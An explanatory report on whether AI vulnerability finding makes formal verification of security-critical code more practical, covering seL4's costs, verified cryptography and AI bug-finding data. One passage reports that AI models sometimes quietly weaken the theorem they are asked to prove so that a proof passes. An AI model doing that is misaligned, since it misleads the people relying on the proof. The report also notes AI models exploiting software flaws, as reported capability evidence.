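# Whether AI-assisted vulnerability discovery makes formal verification of security-critical software more practical

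## What formal verification is and why AI might change its cost

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. Researchers began building tools for it in the 1960s and have since used them to verify a few notable systems, including seL4, an operating system kernel whose proof took about 20 person-years. Almost all other software is unverified. Its developers test it, release it and fix the flaws that turn up later.

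During 2025 and 2026, AI systems became good at finding security flaws in existing code and at writing the proofs that had made verification expensive. Several researchers and companies have concluded that proving security-critical code correct is becoming both more necessary and more affordable. Whether they are right depends partly on what a proof about a program consists of, which a very small function can illustrate.

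### A test and a proof of one small function

Here is a function in the programming language C that reads one number from an array, a row of values side by side in memory:

```c
int read_at(const int *a, size_t n, size_t i, int fallback) {
    if (i < n)
        return a[i];
    return fallback;
}
```

The caller supplies the array `a`, its length `n`, a position `i` and a fallback value. Positions count from 0, so the last valid one is `n - 1`. The `if` matters because C does not stop a program from reading past the end of an array. Such a read can crash the program or return whatever lies next in memory, which could be a password.

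A specification is the precise mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do. For this function it could run as follows. For every array `a` of `n` readable integers, every `i` and every `fallback`:

- if `i < n`, the result equals `a[i]`;
- if `i ≥ n`, the result equals `fallback`;
- the function never reads outside the array, and changes nothing in memory.

Now suppose the programmer had typed `i <= n`. A tester who tries positions 0, 2 and 10 on an array of three numbers gets the right result each time. Only position 3 goes wrong for this array, and even then the program may continue with a stray number and no visible error. Fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, would quite likely find this mistake. But on an ordinary 64-bit machine, `i` and `n` alone have 2^128 possible combinations, and mistakes in real code can depend on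 much more unusual inputs.

The proof for the correct version has two cases. If `i < n`, the function returns `a[i]`, and the read falls inside the array because the type of `i` rules out negative values. If `i >= n`, the function reads nothing and returns `fallback`. These are the only two cases, so the proof covers all 2^128 combinations without running any of them. The same proof fails on the version with the typo, because the code there guarantees only `i <= n` and the specification requires `i < n`. The bug is that the code allows a read at `i = n`.

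In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) uses terms from logic to distinguish testing, which makes "exists" claims, from verification, which makes "forall" claims. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that a failed attempt to exploit a repaired program is evidence that the repair worked, but not a mathematical proof of security.

The "forall" covers only calls that meet the specification's conditions. If a caller passes 10 as the length of an array of three, the guarantee does not apply. The proof is also strictly about a formal model, a mathematical description of the program and the machine it runs on. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean: the specification, the model, the hardware, and the proof checker (the small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof). If the specification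 had omitted the second clause, a version that returned garbage for bad positions would pass. If the programmer had declared `i` and `n` as signed integers while the model treated them as whole numbers from 0 up, the proof would succeed and the real program would still accept position -1.

Real projects have run into such errors. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which proves properties of a small teaching operating system called xv6, reports finding a bug in the processor model its own proof relied on. The security firm Trail of Bits exploited a bug in the proof assistant Lean to get a bogus proof past its checker (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher fuzzed a verified compression program and found a memory error in the supporting code that Lean programs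 run on.

Sources disagree about how much must still be trusted after verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that verification radically shrinks the list of things to trust. Keles thinks the list is still huge, even for proofs about the compiled machine code, and wants people to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified". The array read example suggests why both can be right. Its specification is about as long as its code, so checking the specification takes about as much reading as checking the code. Verification is useful when the program is long and the requirement is short, such as "never reads outside its arrays", which stays the same length for a library of any size.

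### Proof assistants and automated verifiers

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, lets a person write a proof as a kind of computer code, which a proof checker then verifies. It can express nearly any requirement, but the person has to supply the ideas and, traditionally, do a lot of tedious work.

An automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, works on annotated code. The programmer writes the requirements next to the program (for the array read, the clauses above), the tool turns both into logical formulas, and an automatic logic solver looks for a proof. The solver would easily handle the array read, but on harder code it often fails to find a proof, and the error message may not show whether the problem is in the code, an overly strict specification or the approach to the proof. Automated verifiers also tend to have a larger trusted base, because their users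 must usually trust the solver and the translation into formulas, which together are far more code than a proof checker.

### Which property a proof covers

Memory safety is the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. It is the third clause of the specification above, and it is a weak requirement on its own, since a function that ignored `i` and always returned `fallback` would satisfy it. Even so, attackers often exploit programs that lack it. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that memory-safety defects account for about 70% of serious issues at organisations such as Microsoft. The paper proves memory safety for parts of liblzma, the compression library inside the widely used xz-utils package. As its introduction notes, the well-known attack on xz-utils went through the build and release process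 and used no memory-safety defect, so a proof of this kind would not have prevented it.

Functional correctness means that a program does exactly what its specification requires, which for the array read means all the clauses together. Cryptographic code is a natural candidate for verifying this property. Programmers rearrange it for speed, so it looks little like the algorithm in the published standard, and Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that one arithmetic error can undermine an otherwise sound design.

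Protocol-level security concerns the messages that several parties exchange, with an attacker somewhere between them. The requirement might be that someone who steals the key to one conversation still cannot read earlier or later ones. Code that correctly implements a flawed protocol is still insecure. For example, verification of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, found a way for an attacker to impersonate a client, which careful programming could not have fixed. A project can also try to connect proofs at different levels. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions.

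### Why undecidability does not rule this out

Formal verification is possible even though no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is memory-safe. This limit follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can always tell whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. For any memory-safe program P, we can build a program Q that runs P and then reads one position past the end of an array. Q is unsafe exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones could also tell which programs stop, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. According to CSET, these limits still apply when AI does the searching.

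But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that answers for all programs. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program, and the array read has a proof in two cases. Checking an existing proof is also a finite, mechanical job. Because of undecidability, the search for a proof is not guaranteed to succeed, so every tool, person or AI model will fail on some correct programs. When programmers cannot show that a position stays within bounds, they can add a check, as `read_at` does, and prove the new version instead.

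### The argument that AI changes the cost

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering. He started from an economic observation. For most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would remove them, because the proofs take expert training and enormous labour. (He put the number of people able to write them at a few hundred worldwide, and called that a wild guess.) Anything that raises the cost of bugs or lowers the cost of proofs shifts the balance, and AI may do both. Put together from his post and from later versions by others, the argument has five premises:

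1. AI makes flaws cheaper to find and exploit, so a guarantee that none of a given kind remain is worth more.
2. Most of the historical cost of verification was writing the proofs.
3. AI can write the proofs, and a proof checker rejects the bad ones.
4. The work that remains, on specifications and formal models, does not cancel the gain.
5. People will adopt verified code and keep its proofs up to date.

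If all five hold, proving security-critical code correct becomes practical well beyond the few systems that have had it so far.

Kleppmann wanted more proofs because he would rather see AI-written code proved correct than have humans review it, which is a different reason from the one in premise 1. Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026) made a related case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, using the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents produced in two weeks for under $20,000 but could not yet prove correct. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, likewise names AI coding as the main reason for the new interest in formal verification.

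In 2026, as AI bug finding improved, a version of the argument appeared that begins with attackers. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* starts from the 423 security bugs that Mozilla found and fixed in its Firefox browser in one month with AI help, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Because an attacker needs only one good bug while a defender has to find them all, Galois concludes that defenders should prove whole classes of bug absent. Verification is Galois' business, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) raises the same concern and reports machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, comes from a source with less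 of a stake. It ranks formal verification ninth in importance, on the grounds that proofs eliminate entire classes of vulnerability and that AI coding agents could make them practical at scale.

How much AI lowers the cost of verification depends partly on how much of that cost was proof writing. If proof writing made up a share *f* of the old cost, and AI makes it *k* times cheaper, the new total is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* of the old one. With *f* at 80% and *k* at 100 (figures chosen only for illustration), about a fifth of the old cost remains, and even free proofs would save no more than 80%. The remaining cost would then depend mainly on specifications and models. Kleppmann expects the challenge to move there, and thinks a specification is vastly quicker to write than a proof by hand. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for another company that sells verification, agree in *The proof is in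 the spec* that the bottleneck has moved, but seem more concerned about it. They note that specifying a queue shared by several processes requires first deciding which property matters, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations are indivisible. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* adds that the field has dozens of formal models that do not fit together, including models of the C language, computer memory and concurrent programs.

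Kleppmann argues that invented steps in an AI-written proof do no harm, because the checker rejects them and the model tries again. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an early example, in which its author, a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, had a model write a 7,800-line proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The author also warns that models sometimes quietly weaken the statement they are supposed to prove, which a checker can't catch because the proof of the weaker statement is still valid.

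The premise that people will adopt verified software has the weakest record. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS that took ten years to develop and has few users, while the unverified OpenSSL remains far more popular. Incentives are part of the problem. Kleppmann observes that users, rather than developers, bear most of the cost of bugs, and the maintainers of open-source libraries would pay for proofs that benefit everybody. Cheaper proofs reduce this mismatch but don't remove it. Kleppmann suspects that the last obstacle will be culture, because engineers will be slow to notice that the methods have become usable.

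### What bug finding has to do with proofs

It is easy to run together several different ways in which AI bug finding could matter for verification, and they support rather different conclusions.

One possible link between AI bug finding and AI proof writing is that the same general improvements in models drive both. Anthropic says it did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code and reasoning. Writing proofs about programs plausibly draws on the same skills. In that case, better bug finders and better provers would arrive together without either helping the other, and progress in bug finding would be at most a sign that proofs are also taking less work to write.

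AI may also change demand for verification. If attackers can find flaws cheaply, a proof that a class of flaws is absent is worth more, even if it costs as much as before. This is the mechanism behind premise 1. But defenders have the same tools, so demand could also fall. A maintainer who can clear out most bugs with an inexpensive AI audit may see less reason to pay for a proof that rules out the rest. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), a paper about AI agents that audit code, notes that verification gives guarantees that an audit cannot, but requires effort that an audit avoids.

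Finally, the tools and findings of bug hunters can be used directly in proofs. A fuzz target is a small test program that feeds generated inputs to one entry point of a library. For `read_at`, it would pick random values of `i` and `n`, build an array of length `n`, call the function and watch for a crash. Replacing "random values" with "all values" turns the target into a theorem to prove, with the assumptions about the caller already included. Anthropic's project on open-source libraries turned tests into proofs in this way. This is the only way bug finding directly reduces the work of verification, because the fuzz target saves someone from writing a first specification. Verification can also help find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model can serve as a reference against which to fuzz the real program, and the xv6 team found 11 bugs while verifying a kernel of 6,657 lines.

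## What proofs cost by hand, and where they were used

The argument's second premise is that most of the work of verification has historically been writing proofs. This is partly documented, because the seL4 team recorded and published its hours. Others often quote these figures, sometimes incorrectly.

### The seL4 microkernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine, so a flaw in it can expose everything else. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. It provides threads, message passing and separate memory for each program, and leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. The microkernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly (direct processor instructions). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the C code functionally correct, and finished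 in July 2009.

The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does but not how. Its scheduler, for instance, picks any thread that is ready to run. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype written in Haskell, also defines how, and its scheduler searches queues in order of priority. The C code adds memory layout and optimisations. The team proved that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the executable one allows, so the C code obeys the abstract specification.

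Most of the difficulty was in the invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, when seL4 deletes an object, no usable reference to it may remain anywhere in memory. Searching all of memory would be far too slow, so the kernel makes one quick local check instead. Proving that this check is enough takes a chain of invariants about how objects relate to the permissions that refer to them. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and had to show that every kernel operation preserves each one, including operations with no obvious connection to it.

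The team's accounts divide the effort as follows. Most of the numbers are rough estimates that the team describes as conservative.

| Part of the work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| General frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Executable specification | 0.2 |
| Proof that the executable specification obeys the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code obeys the executable specification | 3 |
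| Total | 20.5 |

Verification took 20.5 person-years, about nine times as much work as the 2.2 person-years spent designing, writing and testing the kernel. But 9 of the 20.5 person-years went into work that another project could reuse. The team estimated that verifying a new kernel with the same methods would take 6 person-years, or 8 including writing the kernel. Under a standard cost model, building a kernel of this size conventionally would take 4 person-years, so the verified one would take about twice as much work.

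The original cost $362 per line of C, or roughly $3 million, and the team, which had built the tools, forecast that a repeat would cost $127 per line. It compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for one of the higher levels of security certification, which gives less assurance than a proof about the code. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) later gave a less favorable figure of about five times the cost of good ordinary engineering, which is closer to what the project had actually spent.

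Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the code. The proof exposed another 144. These were mostly typos, misreadings of the specification and places where someone had forgotten to update the code. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the team had already found those while proving the executable specification.

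Proving functional correctness also reduced the work needed for later proofs. Once the C code is proved to obey the abstract specification, many security properties need to be proved only for the specification, which is much simpler. Proving this way that a program cannot change data without permission took 0.6 person-years, which the team estimated was a tenth of the work of proving it directly about the code. Proving that a program cannot read data without permission took about 3.4 person-years.

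Trustworthy Systems counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The proof leaves out the other 1,200, which start the kernel up, and the assembly code. It assumes that the hardware works and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and it does not rule out leaks through timing. At first it also assumed a correct compiler, but the team later removed that assumption by spending about 2 person-years on an automatic comparison of the compiled machine code with the C.

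There is some practical evidence that the result is worth having. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter, flew successfully in tests running seL4 as part of a US defence research programme. Klein and colleagues report that professional attackers, given full control of a Linux system running on top of the kernel, could not break out of that system. The same attackers had succeeded against baseline versions of the programme's vehicles.

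### The cost of changing seL4

The team changed the kernel both while proving it and afterwards, and each change meant repairing whichever proofs depended on the old code.

| Change | Work to re-prove |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, about a day to write | 2–3 days |
| New system call that batches existing ones, one day to write | under a quarter of a person-month |
| Redesigned scheduler | 9 person-months |
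| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, several person-months to write | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions for replying to a message, under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The reply permissions in the last row took little code but broke many invariants. The kernel creates these permissions on the fly and deletes them after one use, whereas the existing invariants relied on careful conditions whenever the kernel created or deleted a permission. Repairing them took 17% of the original proof effort. Interrupts and address spaces were a much larger addition, but they needed only minor adjustments to the old invariants. Most of the effort there went into new invariants, which had to hold across the whole kernel. The effort a change requires seems to depend more on how many invariants it affects than on how many lines of code it has.

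Against this, the team could point to one common kind of change that verified code no longer needs, which is fixing implementation bugs.

### Lines of proof per line of code

The proof-to-code ratio is the number of lines of proof per line of the program proved. seL4 has 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, a ratio of about 23 to 1. CompCert, a C compiler, has a ratio of about 8 to 1. Its proof, written in Rocq, shows that the machine code the compiler produces behaves as the C program allows. Klein and colleagues note that CompCert is a commercial product.

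Gernot Heiser of the seL4 team argues in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on the blog microkerneldude, that comparing projects by their ratio of proof to code means very little. If he is right, the ratios don't show that CompCert was about three times easier per line than seL4. One problem is that people disagree about what to count. The 200,000 lines of seL4 proof include proofs that a tool generated automatically. People wrote 165,000 lines, which gives a ratio of about 19 to 1 on Heiser's count of the code. By 2017 the seL4 proofs had passed 600,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of C, or 60 to 1, mostly because the team had proved more things about the kernel and supported more hardware.

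Heiser's main objection is that the ratio doesn't account for how much was proved. For example, a specification for sorting a list of numbers might require only that the output has the same length as the input and is in increasing order. A function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring that every number in the output also occurs in the input rules that out, but the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification also has to require that each number occurs equally often in both lists. The code of a correct sorting function is the same under all three specifications, but the specification and proof get longer each time, so a low ratio can mean either an efficient proof or a weak theorem.

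Here are four of the six systems that Heiser compares, with sizes in thousands of lines:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

People proved seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM in proof assistants, and Ironclad in the automated verifier Dafny. seL4 was the most laborious of the four relative to its code size, but CertiKOS was the most laborious relative to its specification size, at twice the next highest.

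Even the last column is based on the assumption that proofs grow in proportion to specifications, and the best evidence suggests that they grow faster. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from seL4 and two other large proofs about software, about 215,000 lines in all. They measured the size of a lemma's statement by how many definitions it involves, and found that the length of its proof grows with the square of that size, so a statement twice as large tends to have a proof four times as long. Heiser finds this intuitive, because showing that code preserves an invariant means considering all the data that could affect the invariant and all the other code that could change that data, and both grow with the system.

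*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) found a strong linear relationship between person-weeks of effort and lines of proof, for whole projects and for individuals. Klein and colleagues combined these results with their own finding that specification size grows in proportion to code size across seL4's operations. Together, these findings would mean that the effort of verifying a system rises with the square of its specification's size.

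The quadratic pattern appeared within each project they studied, but the constant in front of the square varied widely between projects. The pattern was also much weaker before they discounted details that a lemma mentioned but its proof never used. A broader study of about 200 entries in Isabelle's public archive found the pattern in only about 50, though software proofs were well represented among those. All of the data comes from Isabelle, so the pattern may not hold for automated verifiers. Klein and colleagues regard predicting how much work a new project will take as an open problem.

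If the pattern holds, dividing a system into independent parts should help a lot. Suppose the effort is proportional to S², where S is the size of the specification. Splitting the system into k equal parts gives an effort proportional to

k × (S/k)² = S²/k,

so ten parts would need a tenth of the work. Heiser, who gives this calculation, calls it vastly oversimplified, since the parts' specifications will together be longer than the original and somebody also has to prove that the parts fit together. It also does little for seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else. Cryptographic code is a better candidate, because a programmer can usually break it into subroutines that each compute one well-defined thing.

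### Verified cryptography

Some verified cryptography is widely used. Firefox includes routines from HACL\*, a library that researchers wrote and proved correct in the language F\*. Chrome uses arithmetic from Fiat Cryptography, a tool that generates code together with a proof in Rocq. The Linux kernel has included code from both.

Recent work has concentrated on algorithms that should resist quantum computers, especially ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The US standards agency NIST has published an exact standard for each. Cryspen (2025), a company that sells verified cryptography, presented a verified implementation of ML-KEM in 16,000 lines of Rust. A tool translated this into a 28,000-line formal model in F\*, and the slides list about 21,000 lines of F\* proof, from the underlying mathematics up to the interface that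 other programs call. Taken at face value, that is about 1.3 lines of proof per line of Rust. The proof relied heavily on an automatic logic solver, but Cryspen says it still needed many manual proofs and annotations.

Verification need not make code slower either. Fast versions of ML-KEM use processor instructions that handle many numbers at once, which makes the code hard to relate to the standard. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes a proof that one such assembly implementation is correct for every input. The code is as fast as unverified code written for the same processors.

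Code that a project leaves unproved can still cause failures. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries marketed as formally verified. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover. One of these, a byte-order mismatch between two versions of the same routine, caused decryption failures in Signal. Users who hear that a library is verified may not know which parts the proofs cover.

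### Apple, Microsoft and Amazon

Apple's cryptographic library, corecrypto, is in all of its operating systems and runs on more than 2.5 billion active devices. In May 2026 Apple published its implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with proofs that they follow the NIST standards. The code is partly portable C and partly assembly hand-tuned for Apple's processors.

To prove the C code correct, engineers first translated it by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms, and used a tool called SAW to check that the translation matched the C. A translator that Galois built to Apple's specification then turned the Cryptol into formulas in Isabelle. Engineers also translated the NIST standards into Isabelle by hand and proved that the two Isabelle versions agree, which took more than 50,000 proof steps. They proved that each assembly routine gives the same result as the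 C routine it replaces, which is easier than comparing it with the standard directly.

Running SAW would expose a mistake in the hand translation of the C, but might not expose one in the hand translation of the standard, because nothing formal exists to check that translation against.

The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. In rare cases a number could leave the range that the next subroutine expected, making the output wrong, and the existing tests did not catch this. Apple's engineers also found an error in somebody else's proof and repaired it for their own use. Apple's proof assumes that the compiler is correct. A limitation in SAW kept the engineers from covering every message length for ML-DSA, so they tested that part conventionally. They relied on testing and simulation to check for leaks of secret information.

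Microsoft avoids some of the proof work for SymCrypt, the library that supplies cryptography to Windows and Azure, by writing new algorithms in Rust, a programming language whose rules exclude most memory errors. A tool called Aeneas then translates the Rust code into a formal model in Lean. Microsoft explained when it announced the rewrite that C code often requires a proof that two pointers do not refer to overlapping memory, which can depend on code elsewhere. Rust guarantees that any two references through which a program can change data do not overlap.

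The Lean specification follows the published standard loop by loop, so a reviewer can compare them side by side. The team can also run the specification on the standard's official test data. For ML-KEM, they also proved that the specification's main algorithm for handling polynomials computes the intended mathematical operation. The first release, in July 2026, has complete proofs for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, a function that computes short fingerprints of data. Both are in preview builds of Windows. The proofs assume that small, hand-reviewed models of some low-level processor instructions are correct.

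*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), the project's draft paper, describes the public release as a significant subset of a larger development. Neither Apple's nor Microsoft's announcement gives a headcount or a number of hours, so their effort is hard to compare with the 20 person-years spent on seL4.

Apple and Microsoft differ in their use of AI. Apple does not mention it in its announcement, which describes a "tremendous investment of time and deep expertise". Microsoft uses AI agents to help draft specifications, which people then review, and to write and repair proofs, which Lean checks. It reports that work that used to take specialists months now goes dramatically faster, but does not say by how much. Son Ho, who works on the SymCrypt proofs, makes a stronger claim, quoted in a June presentation by Lean (2026): "We are verifying code faster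 than we can write it." This is the view of someone on the project, and a cost per line would be more useful.

Amazon also employs engineers who specialise in automated reasoning. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, two of them, Tomb and Joshi (2025), present a way to check whether a specification is too weak. Their method marks code as uncovered if it could be replaced with anything and the proof would still succeed. Suppose the specification of `read_at`, the array function from the previous section, lacked its clause about positions outside the array. Then `return fallback` could be changed to `return 7` and the proof would still succeed, so that line would count as uncovered. However, the method cannot determine whether the specification requires the right behaviour.

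### What the successful projects have in common

The verified programs are small. seL4, CertiKOS, SeKVM and Ironclad each have under 10,000 lines of code, and the cryptographic routines are similar in size or smaller. Most also had an exact specification that was unlikely to change. Apple and Microsoft worked from published standards, and CompCert from the C language, which changes slowly. The exception is seL4, whose team had to write the specification but also controlled the kernel, and could change either one to suit the proof.

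In all these cases a mistake is expensive and the code has many users or protects something critical, so an organisation could justify paying for proofs. A typical business application has none of these features, and its requirements are vague and change monthly.

Looking only at finished projects makes verification seem more reliable than it was. Verisoft-XT, a German research project, set out to prove the functional correctness of Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine. The researchers abandoned that proof and demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised program instead.

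### Specification, model, proof and upkeep

The seL4 figures give a rough test of the premise. Of the 20.5 person-years, about 54% went into proofs about the kernel, 44% into general tools and libraries, and 3% into writing the specifications. The share spent on proofs, *f* in the previous section's formula, was 54% for this first project of its kind and would be about 95% for a similar project that inherited all the tools. If the proofs had taken no effort, the first project would have taken roughly half as much work, and the second would take almost none.

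The 3% for specifications is probably too low. While proving that the executable specification obeys the abstract one, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these fixed bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. The table counts all of that work as proof, though much of it was deciding what the kernel should do. Even if AI writes the proofs, people may still have to make those decisions.

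The invariants look more promising for AI. They took about 80% of the 8 person-years spent on the abstract and executable specifications, which is more than half of the proof effort specific to the kernel. Finding them takes insight, but a wrong invariant does little harm because it makes the proof fail without changing what the final theorem means.

The share of effort that went into the formal model is harder to determine, because the seL4 accounts include the model of C among the general tools. Later projects have reduced the work of building models. Aeneas generates a model of each Rust function automatically, so people write models only for things such as special processor instructions. Apple still translated its C by hand and, like the seL4 team, put a substantial part of its effort into reusable Isabelle libraries.

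Data on the effort of maintaining proofs is the weakest. The seL4 team said it could not quantify this effort in general, and its examples range from a couple of days to 32% of all the verification work done up to that point, for the interrupts and address spaces. A kernel that gained a feature like that every year would soon need more work to keep verified than it had taken to verify. A finished cryptographic standard hardly changes, but programmers keep rewriting its implementations for new processors, so Apple designed its proofs to let engineers replace one subroutine at a time.

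## Whether cheap bug finding makes proofs worth more

A lot of public evidence now supports the first half of premise 1, that AI has made flaws cheaper to find and exploit. It is harder to tell whether this makes proofs worth more, because defenders can run the same searches as attackers.

### What the models can find and exploit

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested Anthropic's models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes widely used software. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Two earlier models each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels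 and a handful at the next two, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs.

A thousand search runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. At seL4's historical price of $362 per line, the same money would have paid for proofs of about 55 lines of C.

Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software for flaws before models of similar ability became common. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

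How many are that serious depends on who rates them. In April, contractors working for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers (mostly outside security firms) had examined 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical, and agreed that 62% of them were. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, and the maintainers put 51.3% there. The samples differ, but it looks as though people who know the code agree with roughly half of the model's "high" ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities.

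Whether AI has become better at finding flaws or at exploiting them matters for verification. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, assesses the two separately. On a combined index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. For finding flaws, Epoch AI had no benchmark hard enough to tell the best models apart, so it counted entries in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known flaws. Among 21 large software organisations, entries rated high or critical were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Epoch AI later put the June figure at more than 3.5 times the highest month before Mythos Preview was announced.

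Those counts rose partly because people were looking harder. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free model use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) add in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts are an unreliable measure of security because companies don't have to register flaws they find in their own products.

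If AI had improved only at exploitation, premise 1 would be stronger, because attackers need working exploits and defenders mostly don't. Defenders do benefit a little. Epoch AI suggests that a model that can exploit a flaw raises fewer false alarms, because the exploit shows that the flaw is real. There is some evidence that attackers are using these abilities. Galois cites an attempt to break into the water system that serves Monterrey, Mexico, using Claude and GPT models.

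### Fixing flaws is now the slow part

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update, The Hacker News (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
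| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3 a day.

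The real gap is probably smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic normally allows 90 days before it publishes details, and serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch in the spring. On the other hand, Anthropic's figures may make its programme look better than it is, though none of the objections to them suggests that patching is faster. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Garrity found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's own list of individual findings showed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic later lowered three totals because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

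After a flaw is found, somebody has to reproduce it, decide whether it matters and check whether it is already known. Then a maintainer has to write a patch that doesn't break anything and release it, and users have to install it. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. By November it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, sometimes at their request, which left part of the checking to them.

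The open-source project curl, which transfers data over the internet and has an estimated thirty billion installations, is an example of how this affects a small team. Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, as saying that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes a shift in about March from worthless AI-written reports to "high quality chaos". The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since late October they have asked researchers to report minor flaws in public, so that outsiders can share the work. This gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before users receive the fix, which Stenberg saw no way to avoid.

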